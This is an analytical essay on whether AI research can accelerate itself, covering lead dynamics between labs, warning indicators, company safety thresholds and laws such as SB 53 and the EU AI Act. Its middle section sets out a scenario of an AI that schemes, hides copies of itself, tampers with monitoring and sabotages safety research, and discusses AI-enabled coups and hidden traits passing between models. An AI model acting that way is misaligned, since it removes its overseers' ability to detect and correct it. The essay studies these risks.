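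John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues looked for papers led by any of 317 AI companies that had been privately valued at more than $1 billion. ScienceNet.cn (2026) reported that more than half of the companies had never led one. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 per cent of citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 staff had led five or more papers. The study missed blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work, and left out Google, which is not a private start-up. An article reposted by Roughly Daily adds that Chinese firms in the study consistently published more than American ones, so the decline in openness is uneven.

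Labs have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret. A drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, but an AI company that explains a new method usually gets little in return. Google patented parts of the transformer, yet one researcher told ScienceNet.cn that nobody paid Google for it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets.

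Labs disclose less than they used to, but open models still lag by only a few months, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable from one another. Either the other channels have made up for the missing papers, or followers needed the papers less than people thought because the main ingredients were already public. If the second explanation is right, the links between labs are weaker than the short lags suggest.

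### When one private loop would dominate

The most obvious way for one lab to dominate is through a faster cycle. Suppose a gain multiplies by 1.1 every three months inside one lab, but by 1.3 every year when it has to spread through the field. The lab's gain is smaller in each cycle, but it compounds to 1.46 in a year and soon exceeds the field's. Outside knowledge that takes six months to arrive is also worth less to a lab that has completed two cycles of its own by then.

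The usual lag figures would show this only after a delay. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two measures of lag: how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower does not, a four-month gap by the first measure is an eight-month gap by the second. METR found that Anthropic had sped up more than developers as a whole, which would fit a gap of this kind but also has less dramatic explanations.

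A leader could also keep its best models to itself. Rivals could then neither distil them nor use them in research, while the leader kept reading rivals' papers and running their open models. Epoch AI adds that companies with more chips can run more AI researchers, which could widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. Safety concerns have now prompted debate about withholding models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. Parekh describes a debate inside both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train them at all. Keeping models internal would protect the public from some misuse, but it would also prevent other labs from using them in research while the leader continued to use them to improve its own AI.

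Whether a lab gains from cutting those links depends on its own reproduction number. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.8 alone and pass 0.3 to each other. If lab A stops sharing, the joint value falls from 1.1 to 0.8, and neither lab accelerates. If lab A's own number is 1.05 instead, sharing gives a joint value of 1.25, with lab B's gains settling at two thirds of lab A's. If lab A then stops sharing, the rate falls to 1.05 and only lab A keeps accelerating. Lab A becomes the lone leader that Yudkowsky expected, but both labs progress more slowly than if it had kept sharing.

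## Which dangers follow from each way of drawing the boundary?

A lab or model far ahead of everyone else could do things nobody else could prevent. If the whole field moves together, no single actor has that power, but it's harder for anyone to stop the field. How far ahead a leader gets depends on its head start and the shape of the growth curve.

### What a three-month lead is worth

In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed ones, so three months is a realistic starting lead. If a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, three months later, how the gap changes depends on the total elasticity, the sum that Cunningham and colleagues compare with one in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

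Below one, growth is slower than exponential, and the leader's percentage lead shrinks over time. For example, if capability starts at zero and rises by the same amount every month, a leader with a three-month head start is 33 per cent ahead after one year but only 7 per cent ahead after four. At exactly one, growth is exponential and the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. If capability triples every year, a leader with the same head start is always about 1.3 times (the fourth root of three) as capable as the follower.

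When the total elasticity is above one, a fixed lead in time gives a larger capability advantage every month. With a total elasticity of 2, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before a vertical asymptote. If the follower is three months behind, it has nine months left when the leader has six. Their capabilities are then proportional to 1/9 and 1/6, so the leader is 1.5 times as capable.

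| Time the leader has left | Leader's capability ÷ follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 |
| 1 week | 14 |

If capability here means algorithmic efficiency, a follower with four times as many training chips could make up for a ratio of 4. On Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, that ratio corresponds to about nine points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a little over half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The lead grows to that whole gap only in about the last week, where the curve is least believable because a lab can't train and test a new frontier model every few days. If growth instead levelled off at one doubling a month, as in the earlier example with a minimum generation time, a three-month lead would be at most a factor of 8.

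Strong spillovers shrink the ratio by shortening the lag. If the follower learns enough from the leader to cut its lag to one month, the ratio with one month left is 2 instead of 4. To keep the ratio at 1.5, the lag would have to shrink in proportion to the time left, to two weeks when the leader has a month to go. A follower that still has to train its own model could hardly manage that, though one that stole the leader's weights might.

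A leader can also pull away without any asymptote if it alone speeds up. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) imagine a company whose AI raises algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold a year, so that a year of progress at the old rate takes six months. If a rival three months behind stayed at threefold, the leader's advantage would grow from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 4 in a year, and the rival would need another 15 months to reach the level the leader had by then. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is a speed-up of about this size, although the estimate is for finished models rather than algorithms.

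### One system with goals of its own

The danger most closely tied to the model boundary is that one AI system gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it from pursuing goals its makers never intended. Yudkowsky's seed AI had to buy or steal its first extra servers, but in a scenario from Stix and colleagues, the company supplies the resources willingly.

A company tells a highly capable system to improve its AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and freedom. It then meets obstacles, including long ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its objective. Getting round them helps with the task, so training rewards it, and gaining resources and avoiding oversight become lasting aims. The system now schemes, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't share. It hides copies of itself,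 tampers with monitoring, sabotages safety research and gains influence over its successors, and it may control the company before anyone notices.

For this to end in catastrophe, the system must have lasting goals that conflict with its developers' and hide them successfully. Its copies and successors must share those goals or at least cooperate, and Salib's argument gives some reason to doubt that they would. The system also needs enough of a lead to overcome everyone who might resist, including people using other companies' models.

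The last premise is the easiest to refute. If rival models are nearly as capable and defenders can run many more of them, one rogue system probably can't defeat them all, unless the rival models join it. The premise about hidden goals is much harder to test, because a good schemer and an honest model would both pass behavioural tests. A reliable way to read goals from a model's weights could refute it. Stix and colleagues report that researchers have already seen clumsy scheming in controlled settings, which makes the premise more plausible but doesn't show that a model would keep up a hidden plan through months of real work.

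The scenario doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. A system's power inside a company depends on how much work people hand over to it, and a lab could hand over nearly everything even if the reproduction number stayed below one. Acceleration makes the danger worse by widening the lead over outsiders and leaving less time to examine each model before its replacement arrives.

### A few people with the best models

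If the self is the whole company, its models could be dangerous even when they do exactly as they are told, depending on who gives the orders. Stix and colleagues describe how a company could gain great power without outsiders noticing. If software alone drives the acceleration, the company would not need to buy large numbers of chips, which outsiders might notice. Its AI workforce could then outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry, faster than regulators could respond. Human employees can limit a company's power by going on strike, but the company could train its AI workers never to do so.

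*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why outsiders might learn of this late. Public scrutiny of a released model can reveal problems and push the company to fix them. Internal use creates no such pressure, and most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system.

The most serious version is a coup. An ordinary coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI could do much of their work for a small group, such as an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to an unreleased model. Stix and colleagues, drawing on Forethought's 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, describe several routes to a coup. Models might follow illegal orders or have a hidden loyalty to the group. The group might take control of automated military systems, turn an industrial lead into a military one, or paralyse the government's response.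 A company could also gain political power without planning to, if a government came to depend on its AI for critical strategic work.

This scenario requires the lab's private models to be much better than anything its opponents have, and outsiders to notice too late. The models must also obey the small group, and their abilities must give the group control over a country. Regular comparisons of private and public models could show that the gap is not large. Anthropic's secrecy is already incomplete because METR has reviewed its internal data, though the public saw little of it. The models would not obey the group if they reliably refused to help anyone seize power and no insider could secretly train them to comply.

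Taking control of a country is the hardest step at present. A model in a data centre can plan, persuade and break into computers, but a government still relies on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to follow a usurper. This protection will weaken if states hand more of that work to AI.

### Competition without a winner

If the self is the whole ecosystem, one danger is that people could lose control even if no company pulls ahead and no AI seeks power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and, less obviously, because these systems need people's work and cooperation. If AI replaced that work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

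In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, that income would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it. States also rely on citizens for taxes and soldiers, which gives rulers a reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that depends on AI to one that lives on oil revenue and so needs its citizens less.

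Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income is an obvious remedy, but it could solve a problem in one area and create one in another. People would have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Any firm or country that kept people in charge might also lose to less cautious rivals. For a while, people might be richer than ever but matter less. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs.

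The argument assumes that AI will replace people in nearly every role, that institutions serve people largely because they need them, and that those who hold back lose out to competitors. The first assumption would fail if labour kept its share of income even after AI could do most jobs. Norway is some evidence against the second, because it remains a democracy while earning a great deal from oil. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. An international agreement to keep people in important roles would count against the third if countries kept to it.

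Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to this scenario's assumption that feedback always makes matters worse. Societies also produce negative feedback, as people interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. They may act long before the technology arrives, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is approaching.

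Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that AI could help states prevent protests. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Strikes, votes and tax revolts are strongest while employers and governments still need people, so opposition could stop gradual disempowerment if it comes early but might achieve little later. The local opposition that stopped data centre projects in early 2026 is a small example of early opposition working. If Jedlička is right, a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but the future isn't necessarily safer, because the conflict could itself be dangerous.

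Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see institutions as an important source of stability but want serious reforms so that institutions can keep doing their job. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of that essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits.

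Slow institutions offer the most protection against gradual disempowerment, because courts, ministries and hospitals have to adopt AI before it can displace the people who work there. But this protection is mainly a delay. If AI is cheaper and better, the pressure to adopt it continues, so the outcome depends on whether the reforms come first. Slow institutions do less to restrain a lab that uses AI in its own research, since the lab can proceed without any change in hospitals or ministries. Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt that such a lab will soon achieve runaway improvement. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote.

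### How a flaw reaches the next model

A hidden flaw that passes from one generation of models to the next could make all three dangers worse. A model can pass on a flaw, even unintentionally, by writing or choosing its successor's training data, grading its successor's answers, editing the training code or designing the tests.

Developers can screen the training data for flaws. Suppose 80 per cent of a bad tendency passes to each new model, and screening then removes a quarter of that. Each model then has 60 per cent of its predecessor's tendency, so about 8 per cent remains after five generations. But flaws that screening misses might pass to the next model almost completely, or grow if they lead a model to choose data that strengthens them. Faster research fits more generations into a year, so flaws would fade or grow sooner.

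Some flaws may stay within one family of models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although screening the lists would have turned up nothing about owls. The effect disappeared when the two models had started from different base models. A hidden tendency like this could spread through all of one company's models without reaching a rival that trained a different base model on their outputs. It could still spread through open weights, because everyone who adapts them starts from the same base.

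Flaws in the content itself, such as false claims or insecure code, can pass to any model that learns from it. Inside a lab, one flawed dataset or automated grader could affect every model, including those that monitor the others, so the monitors might miss the faults they share. Across the field, flaws can spread through distillation, public datasets and shared software. The spillovers that keep a leader from getting too far ahead can therefore also pass its flaws to its rivals. Separate families of models allow larger gaps in capability, but they also let people check a suspect model against independent ones.

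### Which dangers can occur together

The three dangers make different assumptions about whom AI obeys and how close the competitors are.

| | Takeover by one system | Coup from inside a lab | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI obeys | Nobody | A few people | Many different owners and users |
| Position of rivals | Too weak to stop it | Too weak to stop it | Strong enough to keep competing |
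| Role of acceleration | Widens the lead | Widens the lead | Leaves less time to adapt |

A single AI system can't be taking power for itself and faithfully serving a small group at the same time. The obedience that would stop the system from taking over is what the group needs for its coup. But a coup could lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust their models with work that people used to do, and they couldn't recruit many people to watch the models without risking exposure. If the models turned out to be scheming, the coup would have removed the institutions best placed to stop them.

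Gradual disempowerment can't continue in the same form once there is a single winner, because it depends on competition that nobody controls. The winner could end that competition and might give people their roles back, though it would have little need to. Before anyone wins, gradual disempowerment could make a coup easier, because a government that has replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI has fewer people who could refuse an illegal order.

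If a lab's software loop can sustain itself, a takeover or coup would be the more urgent danger, because the lab could gain a dangerous lead within months, while most institutions would take years to hand their work to AI. If no lab can gain such a lead, gradual disempowerment is still possible. It doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration, only that AI become cheaper or better than people at enough of the work.

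## What would warn us that a loop has begun to sustain itself?

The most urgent danger depends on whether one lab's research loop can sustain itself, so it would help to find out early. An upward bend in a graph of AI capability over time could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but it could also have other causes. A loop can also become self-sustaining without noticeably bending the line.

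### Why a steep curve is weak evidence

Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes a formula for how fast gains amplify when improvements take time to feed back into research. Let *N* be the reproduction number and τ the delay in years. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which research would slow down without any feedback, as the easier ideas run out. When *N* is close to one:

growth rate of a small extra gain ≈ *h*(*N* − 1) ÷ (1 + *hN*τ)

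If nothing else changes, the pace of progress at first grows at the same rate. Suppose a lab has an *h* of 0.5, a delay of six months and an *N* of 1.1. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.5), or about 0.04. The lab's loop sustains itself, but the pace of progress rises by only about 4 per cent a year, which would be very hard to see in benchmark scores.

Suppose a second lab has an *N* of 0.8, so its gains fade. It doubles its research budget, which in this model immediately doubles its pace. A year later it is slowing down but still moving about 50 per cent faster than before the increase. Anyone who compared the two labs' curves would worry more about this one, even though its gains are fading.

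Faster research and shorter cycles would make the first lab's loop easier to detect. If *h* were 2 and the delay were three months, the pace would rise by about 13 per cent a year with the same reproduction number.

AI capabilities have already begun to improve faster once, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, almost a year before Anthropic previewed Claude Code. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted scores that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of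 acceleration, again driven by reasoning models.

The post *METR Time Horizons* describes the same pattern in the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Before 2024, that length grew about threefold a year, and since then it has grown about tenfold a year. The post predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets.

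METR's estimate for Anthropic is better evidence than a bend alone. Its baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of the first gains from reasoning models, and METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. But the estimate covers only one change of pace. Burtsev recommends checking, over several development cycles, whether gains in research ability are becoming more effective at producing further gains.

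### Tests of a single model

At the model boundary, the natural thing to watch is a model's skill at AI research. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven open-ended engineering tasks. The best agents of the time scored four times as high as human experts with two hours per task, but only half as high with 32 hours. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether models can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. CORE-Bench is easier because it supplies each paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that models succeeded on about 20 per cent of it in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later, leaving better models little room to score higher.

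A saturated test stops being informative just as more capable models arrive. METR had a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which could handle tasks at least 16 hours long, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) include such tests among the 14 measures they propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They point out that most of the tests cover software engineering, which has clearer goals and quicker feedback than real research. Rising scores can therefore show that automation is getting closer without showing how close it is. Newer tests, such as TASTE and Owen and Bye's test of invention, cover some of what is missing, and models do much worse on them.

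Chan and colleagues also suggest giving the same tasks to people, to AI systems and to mixed teams. If the AI systems did better alone than with human partners, people would no longer be adding much to that kind of work.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can do research. The ignition test on AIDE² came closer to measuring feedback, because it compared how well an older and a newer agent improved the same starting code. Repeating the test over many generations could show whether gains amplify at the model boundary. It still wouldn't measure bottlenecks elsewhere in the company, such as a shortage of chips for testing the agent's ideas.

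### Measures inside a lab

A model excellent at research makes little difference if nobody tests its ideas, so most of the measures Chan and colleagues propose concern the lab as a whole. The table lists some of them, with the main ways each could mislead.

| What to measure | Possible warning | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Staff spend less time writing code and more time directing and checking AI | Hours don't show how much anyone discovers |
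| Number of researchers | The lab needs fewer people | Hiring may continue as long as people are the bottleneck |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Chips replace salaries | Larger experiments also raise the share |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Staff adopt AI's proposals with few changes | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows to include important actions | Agents may rarely use the permission |
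| Faults in AI's work | More faults get past reviewers | The count leaves out faults that nobody finds |

The measures of decisions, permissions and faults also show whether people still control the research, which matters even if gains are fading. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. More AI involvement in major decisions would be much more worrying if faults in AI's work were also rising.

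The share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers may be the most useful number, because Cunningham and colleagues connect it to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If a lab spends half its research budget on running AI researchers and divides its money efficiently, one point raises its total research effort by about 7.5 to 15 per cent.

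Their calibration puts the threshold at about 15 per cent per point, so to reach it a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget on AI labour. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent and the necessary share to between a quarter and a half. These figures rest partly on a 2023 study of much older models, and a lab that overrates its agents might spend more on them than they are worth. Even so, the figures give outsiders a range to watch for. OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share of research computing that goes to coding would mean little if the share rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent, but a great deal if it rose from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

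Shorter gaps between model generations would also matter, because they reduce the delay in Burtsev's formula. Release dates are a poor guide to these gaps, since a company can launch several variants within weeks or use a model internally for months before launch. The useful figure is the time from a model's first use in research to the first use of a successor it helped build.

A rise in code output is the most likely cause of a false alarm. Suppose a lab's engineers write eight times as much code and test eight times as many ideas on a small scale, but the lab still has only enough chips for ten large experiments a month. Unless the extra tests help it choose those ten better, research moves no faster. A reader commenting on Kwa's note described something similar: product ideas had become quicker to test, but good ones turned up about as often as before. Counting the improvements that reach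 the final training run would help show whether the extra code is speeding up research.

Staff estimates can also cause false alarms or false reassurance, because people disagree about how to convert them into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research disputed this and guessed that making staff about five times as fast would be enough. Staff report a fourfold gain, which is far from enough for a doubling by Anthropic's conversion but close to enough by Redwood's. METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that Redwood's estimate was closer.

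Waiting for full automation would also be a mistake. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the report's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI did all of it.

### When models rate their own work

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own way of measuring the pace of AI development. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company released the 26 per cent estimate with three other measurements. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says Anthropic has reported on AI's role in development, people's ability to oversee and stop AI agents, and the resources used.

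The weak point of the 26 per cent estimate is that Anthropic's own models made it. They might credit Claude too often, for example because it writes most of the text in a session even when a person had the key idea. But a constant error of this kind can't explain the trend. If the models wrongly credited Claude with a fifth of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 20 per cent, but it was below 1 per cent.

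The trend could still be misleading if Anthropic used a different model as the judge in August, or if changes in the work had made it harder to tell who was leading. Anthropic could check by having one model rate both months again and having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. A judge from another company would also help, because models from the same family may make the same mistakes. These checks would not be enough if models learned to hide how much they were doing.

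Even an accurate figure would measure how much of the work is automated rather than how much faster research has become. If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that AI alone has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, so much of the gain probably comes from work that people lead with Claude's help. The share that Claude leads could also keep rising while a lab's progress slowed.

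### When every lab looks safe alone

Checking labs one at a time could miss a loop that runs between them. In the earlier example of two labs whose gains fade separately but grow together, an evaluator inside either lab would correctly measure a reproduction number of 0.8 for that lab and report no cause for alarm, even though the joint value is 1.1.

Finding such a loop requires data from the whole field. Researchers could trace how quickly a method that starts in one lab appears in others, and how often it comes back improved. The lag of open-weight models behind the leading model is a rough substitute for this data, but it can also shrink because the leader has slowed down.

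They could also compare progress with total research input. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier labs grow two- to threefold a year, somewhat more slowly than the world's AI computing power. If capability sped up across all developers while those rates stayed the same, the extra speed would have to come from something else, such as AI's own contribution to research or an ordinary breakthrough like reasoning models. A breakthrough should give one burst of progress, while a self-sustaining loop should keep raising the pace. Telling them apart might take several years of data, and by then the loop might be far advanced.

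METR estimates that developers as a whole are moving at 1.4 times the old pace, and Anthropic at 1.9 times. So far, these estimates fit one lab pulling ahead better than the whole field speeding up together. But they don't rule out a loop across the field, which could still be too slow to detect.

### What the labs have released

Cunningham and colleagues published a wish list of data that AI companies could collect and share. They think the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithms improve inside labs, how research spending divides among its inputs, and how much AI contributes to technical advances.

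| Data they ask for | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Estimates of total staff |
| Computing power for experiments, by area and over time | An estimate for OpenAI in 2024, and similar ones for Chinese companies |
| Computing power for running AI researchers | The hundredfold rise in coding's share at OpenAI, without the share itself |
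| Total research spending, adjusted for prices | Estimates of computing costs at several labs, based on company filings |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Anthropic's 26 per cent, which counts work led and not advances made |
| Experiments that randomly vary a team's staff, chips or AI | Staff surveys, and METR's trials with developers outside the labs |

Most public information consists of outsiders' estimates or ratios without the amounts behind them. Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. For example, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little by itself but doubling both would add a lot, computing power is the bottleneck.

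*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released other useful figures, including the speed of experiments and how often people have to step in on tasks of different lengths. The intervention figures are relevant to closure, the share of a potential gain that reaches a successor, because frequent interventions can delay AI's work.

METR has seen far more than the public, but according to Lorica, it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. That is a real concern, because publishing research details could strengthen the links between labs, but withholding them also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

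Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would help detect a loop across the field, but they could hide a single lab moving ahead of the others, so governments would need each company's figures as well.

More data would not settle when to act. *Comprehension Audits* points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published measures would trigger limits. The measures also don't show whether staff still understand the research. Even a numerical threshold leaves room for dispute. METR, for example, disagreed with Anthropic over the twofold threshold in the company's safety policy.

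### What forecasters expected

In 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at prediction) how likely it was that effective compute would, by 2029, start to grow three times as fast. Effective compute combines training computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

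Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so when the index climbs 1.9 times as fast, effective compute is growing at about 1.9 times its old rate. In a rough comparison based on METR's 2026 estimates, Anthropic took just over a year to go nearly half the way from its old pace to triple that pace, though developers as a whole have gone only a fifth of the way. The forecasters' event now looks more likely than either group thought, unless the acceleration turns out to be another burst that fades.

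Later forecasts, such as Clark's and Kokotajlo's, are bolder but concern different events, namely AI that can build its own successor and AI that surpasses every human expert. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Any of these events could happen while the reproduction number was still below one, given enough new chips and staff.

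## Which rules can act on a model, a lab or the whole field?

A warning that a loop has begun to sustain itself is useful only if someone can act on it. Nobody can fine a model, so every rule on AI binds companies, governments or individuals. The rules differ in whether they are triggered by one model's abilities, a company's size or speed, or conditions across the whole field.

Commonly proposed rules also differ in whether they change the pace of research or its feedback, a distinction made in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

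| Rule | What it changes | Result in Burtsev's model |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research budgets or staff | Research effort | Progress slows, but the reproduction number stays the same |
| Mandatory human review of AI's research | Closure | The reproduction number falls if fewer gains reach a successor |
| Waiting period for new models | Delay | The reproduction number stays the same, but gains amplify more slowly |
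| Limits on what labs share | Links between labs | The field's joint value falls |

If mandatory review cut closure by a quarter, a reproduction number of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, and each round of gains would be smaller than the last. A rule that seems merely administrative could therefore do more to prevent runaway progress than a large budget cut, though nobody has measured closure at a real lab.

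### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a safety policy with thresholds for AI that does AI research.

| Threshold | Trigger | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | One model's usefulness |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | One model's skill, or the company's speed |
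| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | One model's skill |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed against the past |
| Anthropic | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Speed against the field's past pace |

A lab could cross one of these thresholds while staying far from another. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is almost exactly at Anthropic's own threshold but far below OpenAI's fivefold one. OpenAI's test also comes late, because a lab that had kept up five times the 2024 pace for three months would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate.

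Small differences in wording can also change whether a lab has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic revised its policy to version 3.1, it acknowledged that readers could take the threshold to mean a doubling of either overall AI progress or researchers' productivity. If it means productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it some time ago, since its staff report producing four times as much with AI. If it means overall progress, as Cotra reads it, it is a close call. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic now says it meets the threshold.

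Reaching a threshold in a lab's policy triggers modest duties. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. Google DeepMind reviews the safety case before release and, for research abilities, also before large-scale internal use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies largely on risk reports, some of which get outside review. Meeting Anthropic's threshold does not by itself trigger a pause.

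Each company decides whether it has crossed its own line. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside groups had tested the model's biology and hacking skills, but none had tested it for self-improvement. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defines what safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. Another weakness is that no threshold in the table measures feedback. Anthropic's comes closest because the speed-up must plausibly come from automation, but a lab could double its pace through automation while each gain produced less than the one before.

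### Laws on what happens inside a lab

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

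This gives officials some information about models that the public has never seen. But the state can't order a company to stop using a model, and the law doesn't require companies to report how fast research is going. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic was earning about every 11 minutes at its May 2026 rate.

SB 53 also gives companies' own policies some legal force, since a company that breaks its published framework can be fined. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such policies served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. But the company still writes the framework and can change it. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. It dropped that unilateral promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, and had reached version 3.4 by July.

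The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter assess the risk of losing control of a model, partly by considering whether it can automate AI research. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit both the Code and SB 53.

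The Act's weak point is that it covers models based on whether companies place them on the European market. Its preamble largely exempts a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A lab could argue that the Act didn't cover a model used only for research in California, even if that model had designed everything the lab later sold in Europe.

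American federal measures are voluntary. An executive order from June invites developers to give the government access to frontier models 30 days before public release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. If a lab used a model internally for six months before releasing it, officials would see it after five months. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the framework for evaluating these models but would not disclose its contents. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists two June proposals for Congress to consider, a blueprint from OpenAI and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act.

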